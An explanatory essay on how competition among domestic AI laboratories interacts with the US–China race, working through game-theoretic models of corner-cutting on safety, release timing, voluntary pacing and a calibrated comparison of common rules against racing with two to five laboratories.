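# One national AI champion or several competing firms: how domestic rivalry affects a race between states

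## The two races and the choice a state faces

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models come mostly from companies in the United States and China, and each government wants its own companies to be ahead. The *domestic race* is the competition between firms inside one country for customers, staff and the technical lead. The *interstate race* is the competition between countries to reach more capable AI first. A *frontier laboratory* is a firm or public body that trains models near the highest capability of the day.

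A government has limited influence over foreign laboratories, through measures such as restricting chip exports, but far more over domestic ones. It can let domestic firms compete freely, bind them all to one safety rule, favour one of them, or merge their work into a single programme. Each choice changes how quickly and carefully the country develops AI, and may change what its rival does. Competition regulators normally consider how the number of firms affects customers. In AI, that number may also affect the chance of a catastrophe and the country's standing abroad.

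Recent arguments about slowing down show how the two races connect. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American laboratory Anthropic, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. But according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, which quotes him, he said companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because beyond that point Chinese projects pull ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI czar, saw the same lead as a reason to hurry, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying that "every month counts". Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests that speeding up a country's AI now could reduce racing later, since a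 bigger lead leaves more room to pause.

Formal work tends to model one race and leave out the other. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, but its model has two players, both countries, and assumes that governments steer what happens inside them. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks.) The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) model two firms in *Racing to Ruin* and note in a footnote that the players might also be nations. Neither paper models what a state does to its own firms.

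### Who is racing in late 2026

On the American side, Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) counts three companies that began as model developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) and several technology giants that started later, chiefly Google, but also Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Gul regards the frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three released models within ten days of each other, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of the vendors' own announcements. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google released three Gemini 4 models between 10 and 18 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. Meta may be nearer the frontier than Gul allows. Its Muse Wonder model came fourth, behind three Google models, in the general table of ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) for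 16 to 22 November. That weekly ranking is based on blind votes by users, whose preferences are a loose guide to capability.

China has many more contenders. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are the best known abroad, and Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and StepFun also have their own families of models. Gul's more surprising examples are Xiaomi, which makes consumer products, and the food-delivery company Meituan, which in June 2026 released a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. The best Chinese models remain some months behind, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts practically every leading Western laboratory ahead of them.

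In 2024, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* distinguished between races only among companies, races among companies with state backing, and races directly between states. It predicted that purely commercial races would be rarer in China, where the state interferes more often and firms represent its interests. That prediction fits poorly with China in 2026, where, according to Gul, firms compete with each other as hard as they do with foreign rivals.

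Model counts reflect both races, with many firms developing frontier models but two countries producing most of them. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, reports a concentration index of about 490 for frontier model developers in 2025, which is very low on the scale economists usually use, where 10,000 means one holder has everything. By country, the index exceeds 5,000. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in the 2025 sample and American ones 68. Those two shares alone add up to only about 4,000 on the usual formula, so the higher figure probably covers other years or a different set of models, but concentration is much higher by country than by firm either way. A sample of 164 models a year must include many that were well short of the best.

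### Five arrangements

*Open competition* leaves the pace to the firms. Each decides how much to spend on safety and when to release, subject to ordinary law.

A *common rule* is a limit or standard that binds all domestic laboratories while they remain separate firms. It could cap the computing power used in a training run, require outside tests before release, or set a minimum level of security. It works best with legal force, but firms can also adopt one voluntarily, as several American companies did in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. Forethought treats such regulation as the main alternative to merging the laboratories, because it could temper the domestic race without reducing the number of competitors.

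In a *research consortium* the laboratories stay independent and share some of their inputs. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) sketches one version, in which a regulator pairs laboratories that want to share computing power, data or discoveries about model design. The regulator charges a fee on each deal and spends it on alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Sharing also makes the participants faster, so the scheme would accelerate the race unless the fee were high enough to outweigh the extra speed.

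A *national champion* is one privately owned firm that a state favours or protects so that it can compete abroad. The state may give it exclusive contracts, priority access to scarce chips, or permission to buy competitors.

With *one public project*, the state runs the country's only frontier programme. It would usually create this by *pooling*, which means combining the compute (computing power), staff and models of several laboratories. Some proposals would pool the whole West's work. A public laboratory that works alongside private ones is a different option because it adds a programme. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports modelling in which a government project that puts safety first also makes its private competitors more cautious.

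*Consolidation* is any step that cuts the number of independent domestic frontier programmes, by merger, exclusive support or public takeover. In debate, people often use the word more broadly to cover how many programmes train frontier models, who controls them, and what they share.

| Arrangement | Programmes training frontier models | Who controls them | What they share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
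| Open competition | Several | Private owners | Only what they publish or sell |
| Common rule | Several | Private owners, within one limit | The limit, perhaps some safety findings |
| Research consortium | Several | Private owners | Some compute, data or discoveries |
| One private champion | One, or one far ahead of the rest | Private owners who depend on state favour | Little, since the champion holds most inputs itself |
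| One public project | One | The state | Everything |

The columns can vary independently. A government could nationalise five laboratories and keep them as five competing programmes, which would change who controls them but not how many there are. Forethought considers a single project that trains models for many companies to adapt and sell. The benefits of sharing safety research are not a reason to have a single owner, and someone who fears a state monopoly on powerful AI may have no objection to a consortium.

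### A race with shared danger

The case for limiting the domestic race rests on a mechanism that predates AI, in which only the winner gains the prize but a disaster would harm every side. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) illustrates this with the American and German nuclear programmes of 1942. Whoever built a working bomb first would probably have had a decisive advantage in the war. For a time there was also serious fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, until calculations showed that the chance was small.

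AI developers are in a similar situation if advanced systems can cause a catastrophe. A firm cannot use the same money and computing power for both speed and safety, and this trade-off is central to *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). *Corner-cutting* means spending less on safety, or moving faster than safety work allows, to get ahead. It improves a firm's odds of winning but raises the danger for everyone, including firms that went slowly or stayed out of the race.

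An example with made-up numbers shows the consequences. Two laboratories, A and B, each choose to be careful or fast. Winning is worth 100, losing is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −100 to each laboratory. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is fast, it wins 80 per cent of the time. A careful winner never causes a disaster, but a fast winner causes one 10 per cent of the time, and then neither laboratory gets the prize. Each cell gives A's average payoff, then B's.

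| | B careful | B fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A careful** | 50, 50 | 12, 64 |
| **A fast** | 64, 12 | 35, 35 |

If A alone is fast, it wins 80 per cent of the time. When it wins, it gains 100 nine times in ten and loses 100 the tenth time, an average of 80, so its payoff is 0.8 × 80 = 64. B wins 20 per cent of the time, which is worth 20, and loses 8 on average from the disasters that A causes.

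A does better by going fast whatever B does. It gets 64 instead of 50 if B is careful, and 35 instead of 12 if B is fast. The same holds for B, so both go fast and get 35 each, although each would have got 50 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Two separate forces push A towards speed. Suppose both laboratories are careful and A alone speeds up. A gains 30 from its better odds of winning, and B loses 30. This is the *contest*, the part of the race in which one firm's gain in winning odds is another firm's loss, and it adds nothing to the pair's total. Speeding up also creates new danger, which loses A 16 and B 8, or 24 in total. B's 8 is the *hazard externality*, the part of the danger a firm creates that falls on others and that it therefore ignores. A speeds up because its gain of 30 exceeds its loss of 16. A single owner of both laboratories would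 gain nothing from the change in odds and would lose 24 from the danger.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the same two forces for any number of laboratories. It measures danger by the *hazard*, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. Each of N laboratories counts only one Nth of the hazard its own speed adds, but keeps all the benefit of arriving earlier and of better odds of winning. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the contest would disappear, but the hazard externality would remain. Neither calculation includes harm to the public, which would bear most of it in a real catastrophe. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) likewise assumes that a disaster affects firms only by ending their profits, and notes that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also took losses to society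 into account.

The prisoner's dilemma depends on the danger being fairly small. If the chance that a fast winner causes a disaster rises from 10 to 30 per cent, going fast against a careful rival yields 32, less than the 50 from staying careful. Going fast against a fast rival yields 5, while staying careful yields −4. Each laboratory then does best by matching the other, so mutual care and mutual haste are both stable, which makes the game a stag hunt. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the AI race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt as the probability of disaster rises. In this example, the change comes just below 19 per cent, or below 4 per cent if the loss from a disaster is 900 instead of 100.

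If the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement to be careful needs enforcement, because each firm gains by breaking it. If they are in a stag hunt, each mainly needs to be sure that the other is keeping to it. *Racing to Ruin* similarly distinguishes danger so low that a firm presses on whatever its rival does from danger high enough that it would stop if its rival stopped. Some executives talk as if they were in the second situation. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

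The same table can describe a version of the interstate race that Abraham and colleagues analyse if its rows and columns stand for the United States and China. In that race, countries tend to accelerate when being first is worth more than the perceived risk of haste. A government can change the payoffs for domestic firms by punishing those that go fast, but no authority can do the same to two rival states. Polborn also stresses that two competitors are enough to create the danger. A state that merges all its laboratories into one ends its domestic race, but the merged project still has a competitor if a foreign laboratory is close behind.

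### What the choice affects

The number of domestic firms affects safety, speed, profits, security and power, and a change that improves one may worsen another. Safety here means the chance of a catastrophe. Speed is how soon the country's best laboratory reaches a given capability, and so how large a lead the country holds. Profits matter because firms that slow down together may earn more, which makes a sincere safety agreement hard to tell from a cartel. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms. Security concerns theft, especially of a model's weights, the trained numbers that a thief with enough computing power could run. Power is what the owner of a country's only frontier programme, whether a company or the government, could do to everyone else.

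## Why more domestic firms can mean less safety

Two laboratories are enough for a race in which both cut corners on safety. The effect of adding more is less clear. More rivals might push every firm to move faster, but they also lower each firm's chance of winning, and a firm that is unlikely to win has less reason to take risks. Several researchers have studied this question with small mathematical models and reached different answers, mostly because they make different assumptions about what firms own, what firms know and whether firms can respond to each other.

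### A rival close behind

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works without a disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

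A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 minus its *enmity* if a rival wins safely. Everyone gets 0 in a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival winning safely, and ranges from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that every team knows every other team's capability. Then only the top two matter. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ, its safety s, and the level of enmity e. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then wins, and its payoff is its chance of avoiding disaster, which is almost s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader wins and the runner-up gets (1 − e) × s. Overtaking pays whenever

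s − Δ > (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability and e is the enmity between the competitors. If it took more precautions, the runner-up would overtake it by cutting corners. For example, if the leader's capability is 0.9, the runner-up's is 0.6 and enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. At enmity 0.5, the same leader could choose 0.6. Safety cannot exceed 1, so a leader whose lead is larger than e can be completely safe.

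The number of teams affects risk through the size of the lead. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The n teams then mark n points on a line of length 1 and cut it into n + 1 stretches, which have the same average length. The gap between the top two teams is one of those stretches, so it averages 1/(n + 1). At enmity 1 the leader's safety equals its lead, so the average chance of disaster is

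1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1).

The risk of disaster is 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five. Armstrong and colleagues' general formula gives the same figures when enmity and the range of capabilities are both 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same formula.

The average risk rises more slowly with each added team, from 67 per cent with two teams to 75 with three, 80 with four and 83 with five. The formula does not cover a single team, which has no rivals and would choose complete safety. In the model, merging five teams into two therefore lowers the average risk by 17 percentage points, while merging the last two removes it entirely. The model understates the risk from a monopolist because it leaves out the possibility that a real one might still hurry to start earning sooner, or make mistakes.

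#### Enmity and information

Enmity can matter as much as the number of teams. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk falls to 42 per cent with two teams and 67 per cent with five. Five moderately hostile teams are therefore about as dangerous as two bitterly hostile ones.

A government may find it easier to reduce what firms lose by coming second than to merge them. Bova and colleagues studied one way to do this, a windfall clause, in which firms pledge in advance to give away part of any very large profits from AI. If every firm valued the donations as much as its own winnings, a pledge of half the prize would halve enmity in the model. Among five fully hostile firms, that would lower the risk about as much as merging them into two. If firms saw the donations as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, the same pledge would cut enmity by three-eighths and leave the risk at about 73 per cent.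 The pledge only helps if firms believe it, and Bova and colleagues note that a winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts that would enforce it.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved two versions of the model in which teams know less, one where each team knows only its own capability and one where no team knows any capability, even its own. In the second version, each of n identical teams has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety slightly adds danger only if it wins, but it becomes slightly more likely to win, and winning instead of a rival is worth e × s. With capabilities between 0 and 1, the gain and the loss balance when s = 1/(e × n), again with a maximum of 1.

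The table gives the average chance of disaster from the paper's formulas, with capabilities between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every column, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues found this surprising, and thought it was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Laboratories that can compare each other's public models every few weeks are probably nearer the bottom row, where every team's capability is known. At lower enmity, however, knowing every team's capability is safer than knowing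 only one's own. A leader that knows it is well ahead can be careful, whereas one that doesn't know its lead must allow for a close rival.

More teams raise the risk in every row of the table, but the effect can reverse when capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 5 and dropping every precaution gains a team at most one point. If enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3.0 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely with more teams. At this enmity, five teams become safer than two once the maximum capability exceeds about 3.8.

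Armstrong and colleagues still recommended encouraging teams to merge. They noted that splitting a team would help only in very specific situations, and only if the separated teams could somehow not recall each other's capabilities.

### One pool of resources, more firms

In Armstrong's model, each team's capability is random, and an extra team brings its own. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead assume that the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and that each firm divides its share between speed and safety. They find that splitting the pool among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

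A simple contest shows why more domestic firms could mean less safety. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of everything the industry spends on speed, and that this spending totals 100. With two equal firms, one that moves a unit of spending from safety to speed raises its chance of winning from 50 per cent to 51/101, or about 50.5 per cent. With five equal firms, the same move raises it from 20 per cent to 21/101, or about 20.8 per cent. The gain is larger because rivals start with 80 per cent of the chance of winning instead of 50 per cent. The firm also has less reason to worry about the lost safety, which makes a difference only if it wins, and it now wins one time in five instead of one time in two.

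Adding firms eventually takes the industry past what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call a critical market size. Beyond that size, firms still race to achieve AGI, even though they expect achieving it to make them worse off instead of better off.

Firms can keep racing even when each would be better off if nobody built AGI, because a disaster would harm all of them, whoever caused it. Suppose that a safe win is worth 100 to the winner and a disaster is a loss of 100 for every firm. If the chance of disaster is 30 per cent, the winner's expected payoff is 70 − 30 = 40. At 60 per cent it is 40 − 60 = −20, so the winner would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm whose rival built it at the same risk would expect −60, so if someone is going to win, each firm prefers to be the winner. In this example, the critical size is the number of firms at which competition pushes the risk above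 50 per cent.

Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists who built the model, gave the same explanation in an article published by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school. Her co-author Ethan Bueno de Mesquita also concluded that executives who call for regulation while spending billions on development may be sincere, even if they are acting out of self-interest. A rule that binds everyone relieves each firm of the pressure to sacrifice safety, and above the critical size, every firm would gain if the whole race stopped.

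Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it makes AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical size and more dangerous when it is above. Below the critical size, a firm can gain from winning safely, and a bigger budget lets it spend on both safety and speed. Above it, AGI leaves even the winner worse off, and each firm's main concern is that a rival might get there first, so extra money presumably goes more toward racing than toward safety.

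Limits on computing power are therefore a less reliable safety policy than they seem. In this model they delay AGI, which may be valuable for other reasons, but in a market with few firms they could make AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which is a fairly direct argument for a small group of national champions, although the support would also bring AGI sooner.

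According to UChicago Harris, if one company can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should respond by slowing down, which can leave all of them better off. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, a runner-up willing to cut corners overtakes a leader that takes more care than its lead allows. Making a convincing commitment is difficult in practice because a company can announce that it will be cautious and then quietly change its mind.

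*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists, reaches a different result about the number of competitors. In its model, players compete by raising the level of an unsafe activity, and everyone's survival is at risk if that level passes an unknown threshold. All players end up choosing the same level, even if some value the prize more than others, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels are stable. Two players are enough to create the danger, but adding more makes the group less reckless, whereas in other externality problems more players normally make things worse.

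Under the later model, reducing ten firms to three would help, but under the earlier one it could be harmful unless the government reduced the number to one.

### Releasing too early or waiting too long

Competition also affects when firms release their systems, and it can make them too cautious as well as not cautious enough. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares two firms that decide separately with the same firms coordinating to maximise joint profit, much as a single owner would.

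In the first of two periods, each firm either releases its system or holds it back for testing. Tests never flag a safe system as unsafe, but they can miss a flaw. Release always reveals whether a system is safe. If it is unsafe, the firm withdraws it and pays for the damage the firm is liable for. A firm that releases a safe system early keeps more than half the market if the other firm joins later, because it has more user data by then and customers find it costly to switch. The two systems may share flaws, since many AI products are built in similar ways or on the same few models.

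The next table uses illustrative numbers in Choi and colleagues' formulas to calculate expected profit over two periods. A safe system that has the market to itself earns 1 per period, and an unsafe release costs 4.5 in liability. Firms that release together split profits and liability equally. A firm that releases early keeps 65 per cent of the market. Both periods count equally, and the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe.

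| First-period choice | Systems unsafe with 20% probability, tests catch every flaw | Systems unsafe with 28% probability, tests catch 70% of flaws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both wait | 0.40 each | 0.04 each |
| One releases | 0.42 for that firm, 0.28 for the other | −0.07 for that firm, 0.25 for the other |
| Both release | 0.35 each | 0.09 each |

In the middle column, each firm earns more by releasing early, whatever the other does. Both therefore release early and earn 0.35, although they would have earned 0.40 if both had waited. Since testing would have found every flaw, releasing early only made the firms fight over market share. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

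In the right-hand column, tests are less reliable, and an early release teaches both firms something that testing might miss. But each firm would prefer that the other release early. If only one does, it loses 0.07 on average, while the other learns whether the technology is safe and earns 0.25. So neither releases early, and each earns 0.04, less than half of what it would earn if both released. A single owner of the two firms would release early because it would keep the benefit of what it learned.

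Shared flaws make the race to the bottom more likely because they make it more valuable to secure customers early. A firm with a safe system faces competition in the second period only if its rival's system is safe too, which is more likely when the two systems share flaws. If the systems in the middle column had independent flaws, the gain from getting in first would fall from 0.12 to about 0.10, slightly less than the average loss from an early release. Two outcomes would then be stable, one in which both firms wait and one in which both release early for fear of missing out.

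Choi and colleagues find that, for a given first-mover advantage, the effect of competition depends on how risky the technology is. When it is fairly safe, competition causes premature release. At higher risk, the firms wait for each other. At still higher risk, neither competing firms nor a single owner would release early.

The waiting problem is less serious. It means that firms release early less often than would maximise their joint profit. If an unsafe system would do great damage to society, it is generally best for society that neither firm releases early, so a firm that waits to learn from its rival's mistakes may benefit everyone. The argument for early release also assumes that a firm can withdraw a bad system before it does more harm. That is reasonable for a chatbot with a security hole, but not for an irreversible catastrophe, which leaves no second period in which to use the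 lesson.

Choi and colleagues calculate that a single firm would release at the best time for society if its liability equaled the total harm divided by one plus the benefit to consumers, with the firm's profit set to 1. Two competing firms can still release too early under the same rule, because each is also trying to take market share from the other.

### Slowing down without a government

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm decides only once. Real laboratories can watch each other and change course, which makes voluntary restraint possible. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government involvement.

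Each firm can advance its capability at any speed from 0 to 1 and change that speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, which is less than 1 and outside the firms' control. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that limit there is a hazard, which may grow as the gap widens. Even if the firms pause, the hazard lasts until safety research catches up.

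Until a disaster ends it, a firm's profit grows at a rate of α times its own speed minus β times its rival's speed, where β is smaller than α. The firms are *racing* if both go at full speed. They are *pacing* if they are level with each other and advance exactly as fast as safety research.

In the simplest case, the hazard is constant whenever capability is above the limit. Profits grow at g(α − β) if both firms pace and at α − β if both race. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth but exposes the firms to the hazard. If the hazard is smaller than that extra growth, the firms cannot sustain restraint, because either one can get at least the payoff from both racing by going at full speed, whatever its rival does.

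If a leader facing a rival that will never slow down drops to the pace of safety research, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α and avoids the hazard for a while. It will do this if the hazard is larger than the lost growth, so in that case permanent racing by both firms is not stable.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two hazard thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms race. Above 1, they can sustain pacing but not mutual racing. Between the thresholds, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. This is the stag hunt again, except that the firms can adjust over time.

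Fudenberg and Koh give an example in the middle range, with an effective hazard of 0.9. Pacing together is worth 0.40 to each firm, measured relative to its starting profit, and racing together is worth about 0.345. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival is committed to racing, it gets only 0.340, so it would rather race. Both firms prefer pacing together, but neither will slow down first without reason to think the other will follow.

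Under their proposal for restraint, the leading firm must wait while the firm behind continues at full speed until it catches up, and then the two advance together. The leader will accept this if safety research is not too far behind. Otherwise it will keep racing, because waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued danger.

Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all make restraint easier to sustain. Faster safety research helps mainly because firms that slow to its pace give up less growth. But even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can, racing can remain a stable outcome, since each firm may race because it expects the other to. A government that funds more safety research would therefore make restraint more likely without guaranteeing it.

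#### What firms can hide

Restraint depends on each firm noticing when the other abandons it. In a further version of the model, there is a delay before a capability becomes visible to the rival and starts to affect profits and risk. A firm can then race in secret during the delay and build a lead before its rival reacts.

Suppose the firms are pacing and will both race forever if either is caught going faster. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, the formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.61 time units in discovering a breach. If discovery takes any longer, each firm does better by cheating, and pacing breaks down. The model's time unit does not correspond to any number of months, so a regulator cannot use this result to decide how quickly firms should disclose new AI models. In the middle range of hazard, firms can keep pacing only if breaches are discovered quickly enough.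 Below that range they race even if nothing is hidden, and above it they can pace whatever the delay.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest an embedded evaluator, an outside organisation that follows a company's internal research. Their example is METR, which tests AI models. An evaluator that could tell rivals about progress before release would shorten the delay, so firms might accept one out of self-interest. The model probably understates the need for evaluators because it treats unreleased systems as harmless. METR's 2026 pilot assessment, which Fudenberg and Koh cite, covered risks from AI agents that companies use internally.

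This model has only two firms. A third would give the others another competitor to watch, which might also expect a race. This would probably make restraint more fragile, but Fudenberg and Koh do not prove it.

### What decides the direction

A new domestic laboratory's effect on safety depends partly on where its resources come from. If it hires researchers from existing laboratories and bids for chips they would have bought, it divides a fixed pool, and the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is a reasonable guide. If it brings new money and suppliers respond by making more chips, total resources grow along with the number of competitors, and their finding about a fixed pool does not show how risk changes. Experienced researchers and advanced chips are hard to produce quickly, so a divided pool is probably the better description over a year or two.

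The effect of adding firms also depends on how danger accumulates. In the calibrated model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, more laboratories give each one a stronger reason to keep racing. But if each laboratory adds a fixed hazard of its own, the share of compute going to research can fall as their number grows.

The risk also depends on whether laboratories fail in the same way. Suppose five firms each run a system with a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic flaw, and any one failure is enough to cause the catastrophe. If the flaws are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. If all five systems share the same flaws, the chance is 10 per cent, and merging the firms would not reduce it. Independent flaws are a reason to prefer fewer firms, but they also mean that one firm may find a safe method where the others have failed, and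 a single national project would lose that variety. Choi and colleagues found that shared flaws strengthen the incentive to release first, but such flaws also make a rival's experience more informative for a firm that waits. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how good testing is.

Knowing more about rivals can make a race more or less safe, depending on whether firms can react to what they learn. In Armstrong's model, information increases the danger because teams choose only once, and a leader that sees a runner-up close behind knows how much safety it has to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep moving, so information makes restraint possible. A firm that speeds up can expect its rival to notice and respond. A government that made laboratories publish their capabilities could therefore get either result. Disclosure is more likely to help if it comes early enough for rivals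 to react and if they have already agreed on a pace, so that any departure would be obvious.

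## One laboratory or several: a worked calibration

A government considering merging its laboratories needs to know how much safety it would gain and whether a milder measure could achieve the same. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, addresses both questions with a model calibrated in months and shares of computing power. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent with three competing laboratories and 53 per cent with two. A common rule that leaves all three in business lowers it to 6 per cent. Gan assumed the most important inputs, so these figures illustrate how the forces interact and do not forecast a real race.

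### Compute, capability and danger

The model covers the takeoff period, which begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Each laboratory divides its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. The *research share* is the fraction that goes to capability research. At full speed, a laboratory puts 50 per cent into capability research, 5 per cent into safety research and 45 per cent into serving customers, and it completes the takeoff period in 18 months. Its total compute doubles every six months.

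The pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute. More capable models also speed up research, so by the end of the period it runs ten times as fast as at the start on the same compute. Because compute keeps growing, a laboratory that slows down loses less time than the drop in pace suggests. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that halving the share of compute spent on research cuts the pace at a given capability and date to about 71 per cent of what it would otherwise be, but delays the end of the period by only 4.1 months.

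Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger at every later stage. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because a laboratory learns some things by studying the models it already runs. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling that share from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up learning by about a fifth.

The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI, and the risk of it has two sources. One grows with time, because each month that a capable AI system is in use gives it another chance to do harm. The other comes from progress, because training a stronger system is risky however long it takes. Slowing down therefore increases exposure to the first source of risk, but it also gives safety research more time to reduce both.

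If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is 1.39, so the chance is 75 per cent. The 75 per cent and the 18 months are example numbers from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the same example, the risk is 40 per cent if the government caps each company's monthly risk. Gan treats that 40 per cent as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety work continues, and sets the effectiveness of safety research to match. Each month of safety work at its normal level then removes about 8 per cent of all the hazard still to come.

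The key quantity for the race is the hazard the laboratories would avoid by finishing one month later. At a research share of 50 per cent, a month's delay lowers H by 0.108 through extra safety knowledge and raises it by 0.026 through longer exposure. The net reduction is about 0.083, or 8.3 per cent, enough to raise the chance of getting through safely from 25 to about 27 per cent. In a slower race less hazard remains, so another month's delay reduces it by less.

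### Where a racing laboratory stops speeding up

The laboratories compete for one commercial prize. Arriving early improves a laboratory's odds but does not guarantee a win, because customers can switch to a later model. Each month of lead multiplies its odds against a rival by e^k, where k is the contest's sensitivity to arrival dates. With Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A laboratory a year ahead of two level rivals would win 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third if all three were level.

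Every laboratory that gets through the period also keeps a business worth B, whether or not it wins. The prize is worth three times B. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out everyone's stake. The discount rate on future money, r, is 0.25 per cent a month.

Suppose three laboratories are level, and each has an expected payoff of 2B, made up of B plus a one-in-three chance of a prize worth 3B. If one of them takes a month longer, discounting reduces its expected payoff by 0.25 per cent. The delay also lowers its chance of winning by 0.075 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 1.67 percentage points, which reduces the payoff by a further 0.05B, or 2.5 per cent. The total reduction is 2.75 per cent.

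In return, the laboratory lowers the chance of losing everything. In the main version of the model, each of the three laboratories creates a third of the industry's hazard, so one that slows down alone achieves only a third of the saving that all three would achieve together. It keeps slowing down as long as that third exceeds 2.75 per cent, and so stops when the industry's saving falls to 8.25 per cent.

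For N laboratories, the stopping point is

hazard saved by a month of delay = Nr + k(N − 1)p,

where p is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. With a prize of 3B, p equals 3/(3 + N), which is one half for three laboratories. The first term on the right combines discounting with the hazard externality, and the second comes from the contest.

A common rule changes both terms. It slows every laboratory together, so no laboratory's odds of winning change, and whoever sets it takes the whole hazard into account. The rule that maximises the laboratories' joint profit slows them until a further month of delay saves only r, or 0.25 per cent.

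| Arrangement | Hazard saved per month at the stopping point | Research share | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing laboratories | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Five | 12.5% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

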